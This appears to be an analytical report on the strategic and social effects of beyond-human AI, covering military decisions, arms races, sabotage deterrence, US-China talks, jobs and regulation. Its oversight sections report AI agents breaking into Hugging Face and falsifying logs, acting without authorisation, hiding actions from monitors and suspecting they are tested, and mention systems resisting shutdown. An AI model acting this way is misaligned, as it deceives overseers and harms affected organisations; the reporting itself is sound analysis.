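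A human veto might then make decisions worse. Suppose a machine chooses correctly between two options 95% of the time and a commander 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 decisions, they will disagree on average 23 times, with the machine right in 19 of those cases and the commander in 4. A commander who overrules the machine whenever they disagree lowers the success rate from 95% to 80%. A veto helps only if the commander can recognise when the machine is likely to be wrong, perhaps because of information that it lacks. Petrov could do this with his satellites, but a commander may not be able to do it with a machine that has all the same information.

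It would also be hard to prove that the machine was better. A researcher needs about 200 comparable decisions from each of two decision makers to show reliably that one is right 90% of the time and the other 80%. Air defence crews can collect that many in exercises, with clear results. A government decides whether to start a war only a few times in a generation, and historians still argue about whether past decisions were right. The evidence for trusting machines will therefore be weaker for the most important decisions than for small, repeated ones.

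A machine's record in exercises may be a poor guide to how it performs against an enemy who has studied it and is trying to mislead it. If thousands of units run copies of the same model, one successful trick could work on all of them at once, whereas human officers differ in the mistakes they make.

Even a machine with excellent judgement couldn't settle what a war is for. How many soldiers' lives a town is worth, or whether to accept a bad peace, depends on what a country's people value and are willing to suffer. A government can keep those decisions and let machines choose the means, which is roughly what Adams expected. But leaders choose their aims partly by estimating what is achievable and how much loss it would involve. If they get all of those estimates from a machine and can't check them, the machine will have a large influence on their aims too.

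## Would beyond-human AI upset the balance between states?

Some argue that the first state to have beyond-human AI could gain a lead that no other state would ever close. This would be a much greater advantage than better generals or weapons, which countries have had before without dominating the world. In 2014 Bostrom called it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes President Trump's shorter version from November, "whoever wins SI wins". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

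For the claim to come true, three things have to happen:

1. One state gets well ahead in AI.
2. It turns this lead into better weapons, intelligence and production.
3. Its rivals fail to catch up, or to stop it in some other way, before it becomes too strong.

If each step had a 60% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all three happening would be about 22%. So someone can think each step is likely and still doubt the conclusion.

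### What military researchers expected

Shortly before 2010, officers who wrote about very capable AI still saw it mainly as an aid. In *Cognition 2035*, written at the US Air War College, Finn (2009) argued that by 2035 the world would be too complicated for air force officers to understand without AI or enhanced brains. He gave the example of a chess game that lasts 30 turns, with eight moves to consider each turn. Checking every possibility at a billion positions a second would take about 40 billion years. On Finn's assumptions, a machine a thousand times faster could look only about three turns further ahead, so beyond-human AI would have to gain its advantage by judging better which moves matter.

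By 2015 some researchers were worried about the machine itself. Eshelman and Derrick (2015) warned in *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?* that a system pursuing almost any goal might resist being switched off, copy itself and take resources, because these actions would help it reach that goal. They pointed out that US Cyber Command concentrated on human attackers, and they asked the Defense Department to set up a working group on AI that pursues goals on its own.

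By contrast, Hopkins (2022), an American army major, worried about an enemy that could control such a machine. In *Singularity Race*, he compared beyond-human AI with five earlier military revolutions, ending with nuclear weapons. The first to adopt each one gained an advantage, but sometimes only until others followed. He still rated the risk to future American operations as extreme. He expected the machine's owner to protect it, make it even more intelligent, attack other countries' AI and weaken the great powers.

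In *Exploring the Future Operating Environment*, a paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Dear (2024) thought beyond-human AI would all but guarantee victory for a side that had it alone, but would probably not be decisive if both sides had it. He gave a 90% chance that a "knock-out blow" would remain an illusion, and expected most wars to be long. The 90% figure is his own judgement, but his distinction is useful because it implies that the outcome depends on how soon a rival gets the same technology.

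### How long a lead would last

Leads in AI have been short so far. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Companies catch up by reading published research, hiring each other's staff and training their models on the answers of better ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training. A spy could close the gap at once by stealing a model's parameters. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, concluded that AI companies couldn't yet protect their models from the most capable states.

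Secrets have sometimes lasted longer. Eshelman and Derrick describe how the Chinese discovered gunpowder in the ninth century and tried to keep it to themselves, and how Ottoman cannon broke the walls of Constantinople in the fifteenth. The atomic bomb spread much faster, and the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested one in 1949, four years after the United States. Even being the only nuclear power didn't always get the United States its way. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when the Americans had about 50 atomic bombs. To upset the balance between states, a lead therefore has to be large, and the state that holds it has to be willing to use it.

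Computing power is harder to copy than software. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China's chips are "probably many years behind". On 16 November the US government tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. If AI does most AI research, a state with more chips can run more AI researchers, so these limits could extend the American lead. They also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy.

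A seven-month lead would matter much more if progress ran away. If AI sped up the leader's research tenfold and the rival's not at all, the leader would make nearly six years of progress at the old pace in seven months, and the gap would keep growing. If the rival's research sped up in the same way seven months later, the rival would still reach every stage seven months behind, but during those months the two sides' machines could differ enormously. Runaway progress, which is still uncertain, is the best reason to take a lasting lead seriously.

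### From better AI to more power

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. They were writing about human-level AI, but the problems would be more serious if machines went further:

- **Wonder weapons.** One state suddenly gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't strike back.
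- **Systemic shifts in power.** AI changes what makes countries strong, for example by speeding up their economies or by making armies easier to find.
- **Weapons of mass destruction for non-experts.** AI gives small groups knowledge that only specialists had before.
- **Artificial entities with agency.** AI systems act in the world on their own account, possibly against the wishes of their makers.
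- **Instability.** States take dangerous steps because they fear that a rival is about to win, whether or not the technology works.

Of the five problems that Mitre and Predd describe, only wonder weapons and systemic shifts could give one state a lasting lead. Terrorists with a new disease, or an AI system that nobody controls, would threaten the leading country too. Instability could lead to war before beyond-human AI exists. A government that thinks only about winning the race therefore overlooks the other three problems. Mitre and Predd recommended policies that make sense across all five, since nobody knows which will prove real.

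They doubted that a wonder weapon was the most likely result, because new technology has rarely decided wars until armed forces learned how to use it. Britain was the first to use tanks, in 1916. In 1940 France had at least as many tanks as Germany, but Germany had organised its tanks, aircraft and radios to work together, and France fell in six weeks.

Armed forces also buy equipment slowly. Van Joolen's example is the Comanche helicopter, which never entered service. The US Army cancelled it in 2004 after spending about $7 billion. If the leading state needs ten years to turn better AI into new equipment and its rivals are seven months behind in AI, the rivals will match that AI more than nine years before the equipment arrives.

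Beyond-human AI might shorten those ten years. In Ukraine, drone makers have changed their designs within weeks in response to enemy jamming. Dear imagines sensors at the front sending data straight to automated laboratories, which would redesign a drone during the battle. He admits that small errors add up in large simulations of war. Factories would still need metal, explosives and electricity, and building a million drones would take time even with an excellent design.

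The slower changes may matter more. Dear gives a 40% chance that between 2035 and 2050 countries will stop depending on people to create wealth and fill their armies. A small country with many robots could then be stronger than a populous one without them. That would upset the balance between states far more than a single weapon could, but rivals would see it coming for years.

### Cyberattacks

Software doesn't have to be manufactured, so an advantage in AI should show up first in cyberattacks, where it is also easier to measure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a simulated company network to test this kind of attack. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a skilled person about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.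 The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best.

A 30% success rate over 32 steps corresponds to about 96% per step, if the steps are equally hard and independent. Raising that to 99.7% would make the whole attack succeed nine times in ten. A small improvement per step may therefore turn an unreliable attacker into a dependable one. But the simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

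OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. It reserves this level for models that could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks without human help. OpenAI restricted access to the model's full cyber abilities. The classification is the company's judgement of its own product, and it covers what the model can do to computer systems, not what a state could achieve by attacking them.

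VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. These incidents show real ability, but they are poor evidence of national power because no government ordered the attacks. They look more like the danger Eshelman and Derrick described in 2015.

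An advantage in cyberattacks may also fade quickly. Defenders can use similar models to find and repair the same flaws, and an attacker often reveals a flaw by using it. As Russia began its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, but Ukraine kept fighting. A far more capable AI could attack power, transport and communications at once, which might be enough to win a crisis. Disarming a nuclear power would be much harder if its submarines were already at sea with orders for what to do in such an attack.

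### Could AI find hidden nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons limit how far any state can press an advantage. A country that is losing in every other way can still threaten to destroy its enemy's cities, if some of its weapons would survive an attack. States protect their missiles by hiding them on submarines and trucks that move around.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat the loss of this protection as one of the most serious possibilities. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which is superiority in conflicts below the nuclear level, from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave other states unable to resist. AI might help create such a monopoly by locating submarines and mobile launchers.

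In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that accurate missiles and better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. AI could make them even more vulnerable by combining weak signals from satellites, drones and underwater microphones, which no team of analysts could examine in time.

But the attacker has to destroy nearly every target. The table assumes that each target has the same chance of being destroyed, independently of the others.

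| Chance of destroying each target | Chance that none of 10 submarines survives | Chance that none of 100 mobile launchers survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An American Ohio-class submarine carries about 90 warheads, so even one surviving submarine could cause a catastrophe. An attacker would also have to keep tracking each target after finding it. A submarine moving at 10 knots could be anywhere within about 1,100 square kilometres an hour after its pursuers lose it, and within about 620,000 square kilometres, more than the area of mainland France, after a day. A truck that drives 25 kilometres while a missile is in flight will escape unless the attacker keeps tracking it and can redirect the missile.

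In 2025 Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* that these difficulties make it unlikely that AI will end nuclear deterrence. Edward Geist of RAND has pointed out that AI can also help the side that is hiding, by designing decoys and false signals that confuse an enemy's sensors. Dear also expects nuclear deterrence to survive, because a defeated government could still strike back out of spite.

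These are good reasons to doubt a strategic monopoly in the near future, but beyond-human AI might find methods that nobody has thought of. A breakthrough in sensing the ocean could expose every submarine at once, so the table might mislead by treating the chances as independent. Deterrence could also weaken without a breakthrough, because a government that believes its forces are visible may build more warheads or plan to launch as soon as its radar shows an attack. Planning to launch that early would leave less time for someone like Petrov to recognise a false alarm.

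### Why states race

Even a small chance of permanent defeat gives a government a reason to hurry. In a simple model, two states each choose whether to race towards beyond-human AI or hold back. A state scores 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. The last column assumes that if either state races, there is a 10% chance that people lose control of the AI and both states score −10.

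| State A | State B | A's score with no such risk | A's average score with a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | 3 | 3 |
| races | holds back | 4 | 2.6 |
| holds back | races | 0 | −1 |
| races | races | 1 | −0.1 |

Without the risk, State A does better by racing whatever State B does. State B faces the same choice, so both race and score 1, although both would have scored 3 by holding back. Once the risk exceeds about 7%, each state prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will too. But if the other is racing anyway, racing is still better, since holding back doesn't remove the danger. The states can then settle into either both racing or both holding back, depending on whether they trust each other or can check what the other is doing.

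The numbers are invented, but they show why warnings may not stop a race. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some officials would accept a serious risk of losing control if they thought defeat by a rival was just as bad. Governments also disagree about the size of the risk. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Wang, now chief AI officer at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people controlling an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. Trump called the technology "almost completely good" the same month.

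Defensive motives can look the same as ambition from outside. Bessent argues that America's best protection against attacks by Chinese models is for American companies to stay ahead. A Chinese official could make the same argument about American models, and each side would then see the other's efforts to protect itself as a reason to go faster.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states will try to stop a rival from building beyond-human AI, because a rival that controls it can dominate them and one that loses control of it puts everyone in danger. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction", with each state holding back from a bid for dominance because it expects others to sabotage the attempt.

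The threats escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI projects and could then damage them secretly, perhaps through an insider who spoils a training run. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply would come next, followed by missiles. To make accidents and panic less likely, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each step means, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections. They also want states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthen their own chip production. They oppose a secret crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb, because rivals would notice it and might attack.

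The scores in the table can be used to work out how often sabotage would have to succeed to deter a state from racing. If we ignore the risk of losing control and assume that a successful attack cuts the racing state's score from 4 to 1, holding back is the better choice when sabotage works more than a third of the time. If winning is worth 10 instead of 4, sabotage has to work more than about 78% of the time. The threat of sabotage is therefore least likely to deter the government that expects to gain the most.

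Critics have raised several problems:

- **Rivals may not know when to act.** Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that spies could easily miss a breakthrough or think they saw one that hadn't happened. Even Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI does include no threshold that would tell a foreign government to strike.
- **Sabotage may only cause a delay.** The Stuxnet virus destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. A company can keep copies of a model in many places and resume training elsewhere.
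- **The attack comes first.** Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear strike, which is hard to mistake for anything else. MAIM asks it to attack a foreign company's buildings because of what that company might soon invent.
- **Better defences could make things worse.** *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage by computer or by stealth, only the threat of missiles would remain. The situation would then be dangerously unstable.

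The leader in AI would probably also lead in cyber defence and attack. Its rivals could then lose their means of sabotage just when they needed it most, which would give them a reason to strike early.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to such criticism that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they feared for their survival, so governments should work on making the situation stable. That is a fair answer to anyone who hopes the problem won't come up, but it doesn't show that the threats would be clear enough to prevent a race, or that a missile attack on a data centre wouldn't escalate. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that mutual deterrence, unlike a race, would push both sides to slow down. MAIM seems most useful as a warning to leaders that a dash for dominance might start a war. As a plan, it depends on inspections and agreed limits,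 and states that agreed on those would have less need to threaten each other.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have started to talk but have settled little. At a summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular discussions, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next exchange was due by November. InfoCom noted that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't define an incident.

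Several experts told VOA what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could be a reason to use it. Both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, doubted the two countries could agree on much more, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

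On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that AI makes, and not to let AI carry out major military actions by itself. Their agreement covers more than the 2024 one between Biden and Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

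The new promise is also much vaguer. VOA did not find it in any of the written statements released after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how it would work. A person who approves a machine's plan in 20 seconds counts as "involved", and nobody has defined a "major" action. *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that when Trump was asked what minimal safeguards he and Xi had in mind for AI in general, he replied that they hadn't gone into definitions. The same article describes a joint declaration committing the United States, China and Russia to strategic stability, which matters because fear of losing nuclear forces could make AI far more dangerous.

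Meanwhile the competition has continued. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, days after the new American chip limits and while China was threatening countermeasures. The Pentagon had announced plans in September for a new autonomous warfare command. An incident channel could still be worth having, since rivals who expect the worst of each other most need to find out quickly whether an attack was deliberate. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

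## What would beyond-human AI change in society?

Most people live on their own wages or those of someone in their household, so many would first notice capable machines in their jobs. In 2000 Bostrom suggested that economists might come to class such machines as labour rather than capital. A machine that counts as labour competes for a worker's job instead of making the worker more productive, as a tool does.

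### Why wages could rise and then fall

Suppose an accountant prepares a set of company accounts in ten one-hour steps, and the client pays $500 for the set. With no other costs, her employer can pay her up to $50 an hour. Then a machine starts doing some of the steps for $2 each.

| Steps the machine does | Accountant's hours per set | Most an employer would pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $50 |
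| 5 | 5 | $98 |
| 9 | 1 | $482 |
| 10 | 0 | $2 |

As long as the accounts can't be finished without her, each step the machine takes over makes her remaining hours of work more valuable. Once the machine can do the last step too, nobody will pay her more than the $2 it costs.

The table assumes that the price stays at $500. With nine steps automated, each accountant can finish ten times as many sets. If the extra supply pushes the price down to $60, an employer can pay her at most $42 an hour, less than she earned at the start. People who have lost other jobs may also compete for the one remaining step. Wages can therefore fall before machines do everything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) outlines such a path, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before full automation. The path is based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun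 Suh, and its timing depends on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks.

Beyond-human AI wouldn't necessarily be cheaper than people. If a machine cost $200 an hour to run, people who did the same work could still earn up to that. But if computing were the only cost and its price kept halving every two and a half years, that limit would fall to $12.50 an hour after ten years. Work that customers want a person to do, such as looking after a child, might keep its value for longer.

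### The evidence from jobs so far

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

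The 19% is a relative decline, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, their employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 11%, while employment of the same age group elsewhere grew by about 10%. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it more as an aid, employment was flat or rising, which fits the accountant example. Base pay had hardly changed, so employers seem to have adjusted the number of jobs first.

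The cause is harder to establish. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the original finding, published in 2025. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept growing long after rates peaked and remains when they exclude technology firms. They also give reasons to doubt their own result. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the ADP data. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

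In 2025 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay and hours. They found almost no effect of AI chatbots on either, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. According to a business guide by Digital Applied (2026), a study by Anthropic in March 2026 found no significant difference in unemployment between exposed and unexposed workers in the United States. However, SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy, reports that several studies have found less hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

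These results conflict less than they seem to. An average over workers of all ages can hide a drop among the youngest, and a graduate who stays at university because nobody is hiring doesn't count as unemployed. The Danish records also predate AI agents that can do hours of work alone.

AI has changed daily work most in software, but faster coding hasn't led to a matching increase in finished products. Faros AI, which sells tools for tracking software teams, studied data from more than 10,000 developers in 2025. On teams that used AI heavily, developers merged 98% more changes into their shared code, but reviewing a change took 91% longer, and Faros AI found no measurable improvement for the companies as a whole. If writing code is 30% of the work of releasing a product, writing it four times as fast shortens the whole job by only about 23%. The time saved should grow as agents take on testing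 and review, though a company must still decide what to build and find customers for it.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Work gives people bargaining power as well as income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they can't function without them, and that this could end without any machine plotting against anyone. Their argument about governments runs roughly as follows:

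1. Companies and governments replace people with AI because competitors that do so become faster and cheaper.
2. Workers' share of national income, which has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century, falls towards zero. Taxes come increasingly from the profits of AI.
3. Governments then have less reason to keep the public healthy, educated and content.
4. AI takes over much of the work of the police and the army. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and rulers have to take that into account, but obedient machines remove this check.
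5. People may still vote, but they have little left to withhold if a government ignores them.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", whose governments rely on oil or similar income and so can listen less to their citizens. They also think the changes would reinforce each other, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing politics and public opinion.

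Workers could lose influence over the economy without a fall in their living standards. If the economy grew tenfold while workers' share of income fell from 60% to 6%, they would together earn as much as before, but their spending would direct a much smaller part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure even basic needs.

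An obvious remedy is to share out the machines' profits, much as Moravec proposed when he imagined everyone living on pensions funded by robot companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem to the state, because people would depend on the government for income while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue.

A related fear is that a few owners would stay in control. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) notes that a handful of American corporations, backed by banks and government agencies, control most leading AI research. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a leader might use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs many willing accomplices, but someone with enough loyal AI systems could manage with very few. Breaking up the big AI companies would reduce this danger, but it could also increase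 the competition that pushes everyone to replace people with AI.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the gradual scenario leaves out human resistance. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, so society slides towards disaster with no meaningful opposition. In his view, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and the conflict over AI's expected arrival could disrupt society before the technology does.

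American politics in 2026 partly supports his view. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. But people did this while the economy still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a later time when protests and strikes do a government little harm.

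Two cases suggest that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because it already was one. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court their votes. Neither case fully shows what would happen if machines replaced most labour, since Norway still needs its workers and pensioners live among people who work. But both suggest that the rights and ownership people secure before then would matter.

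### Checking a machine that knows more

People can check some work that they couldn't do themselves. An amateur can see who won a chess game between grandmasters, and a computer can verify a proof that no mathematician would have found. It is much harder to check a plan whose results take years to appear, such as an economic policy. People may not be able to judge the plan's individual steps, just as the amateur can't tell which move lost the game, and if they wait for the results, they find out too late to change the plan.

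Testing also becomes less reliable if a system can recognise a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. A model that behaves well only under observation could pass any number of tests. People also can't review everything that thousands of agents do in a day, so developers use other AI systems as monitors. They then need to know whether those monitors are reliable.

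Some evidence suggests that weaker supervisors can still be useful. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, roughly as capable as GPT-2. Many of those answers were wrong. With some adjustments to the training, GPT-4 still performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It did much better than its supervisor, but worse than it would have done with correct answers. This is encouraging for teaching a skill the model already partly has, but the experiment didn't involve a model that was trying to mislead its supervisor.

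In 2026, AI agents repeatedly did things their developers had not authorised, and some broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' activity since the July attack on Hugging Face. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research also found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

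These incidents show that agents pursuing a task will sometimes cross boundaries their developers thought were secure, and that the developers may not notice at once. They are much weaker evidence that the agents wanted power or that people can no longer stop them. The Hugging Face attack began in an exercise, and OpenAI contained the later escape. We also can't infer how many organisations suffered serious harm from the number OpenAI contacted. However, catching these agents isn't reassuring, since a more capable system might make fewer mistakes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so there may still be routes that are difficult to exploit.

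### Medicine and science

The same abilities could do a great deal of good. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he moved from biology to AI because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments. He also expects AI to reduce poverty and to help defend against AI that is badly built or misused.

One early test is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually gets worse. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In a trial published in 2025, doctors in China gave 71 patients either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group.

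The result is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 patients and the trial's main purpose was to check safety. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from the target protein to a candidate drug. It then took more than three years to reach these results, and larger trials have to follow. Beyond-human AI might choose much better candidates, so fewer trials fail, but the trials would still take time.

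### AI as a normal technology

Slow steps like these are central to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can and should control, and think its effects will probably spread over decades. Normal technologies can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet among them.

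Inventing new methods, building useful products and spreading those products through the economy are separate stages, and a benchmark mostly measures the first. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods around electric motors. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, because people are more cautious. Outside researchers found that a widely used American program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases. A hospital that has had such an experience will want a lot of evidence before it trusts the next program.

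Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence alone gives a machine power. They think its power depends on what people allow it to do, so they expect more and more human work to consist of setting tasks for AI and supervising it. They prefer policies that make society more resilient, such as better defences against hacking, and oppose restricting AI to a few approved developers. They argue that such limits would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in the companies that kept access.

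So far their view fits the job figures better than predictions of sudden mass unemployment do. It also explains how a model can solve research mathematics while most offices run much as before. But the electricity comparison has a weakness, because a motor couldn't redesign the factory, whereas an AI system that can do a whole job might fit into an existing company as a new employee does, or help reorganise it. Inside AI companies, where the staff are keen and most of the work is on computers, agents have spread within months. The break-ins of 2026 also didn't depend on the rest of the economy adopting AI.

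The disagreement is largely about whether machines will become that capable soon. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with several of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason to expect slow effects from today's systems, but a much weaker guide to beyond-human AI.

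### Bans, pauses and speed limits

Public opinion has moved towards caution. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports a September poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Bill Joy's call for restraint found little support among politicians in 2000 but now has sponsors in Congress.

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Under the bill, as Cappelletti (2026) describes it in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, developers would have to pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would then need approval to deploy such systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among those who endorsed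 the bill. It has made no headway in the Republican-controlled Congress, and according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January.

A ban needs a definition that a court can apply. Crowell & Moring list several criteria in the bill, including the ability to speed up AI research, to break into secured systems and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Existing models arguably meet the first two. The bill could therefore ban systems already in use or almost nothing, depending on how regulators read the criteria and how many of them a system has to meet.

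Amodei argues for slowing AI development rather than pausing it, because he thinks safe AI is possible and a pause would be infeasible and might let authoritarian states get ahead. In his essay of 30 November he proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the law could also impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model is used to help build its successor. Casar replied that AI too powerful for people to control must be banned.

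Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of this for itself. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, it will wait 14 days after training a model before using the results to make later models more capable. Six METR researchers have had access similar to that of employees since mid-October, and Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, to January 2027. If a company produced a new model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 16%, while a 90-day wait would double it. The 14-day wait gives evaluators some time but would do little to slow runaway progress.

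OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, shorter than Anthropic's delay. The company stopped training its most capable models in September, after a configuration error gave one of them limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. The pauses show that companies can stop when they choose to, but they also decide for themselves when to resume, under pressure from competitors that haven't stopped.

### The White House accord and the law

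On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of oversight: controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor and a committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord is not a law and sets no common auditor or testing method. So each company can choose its own auditor and decide what counts as passing. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* says the text allows for its measures to become law later. In October Trump also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about early February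 2027.

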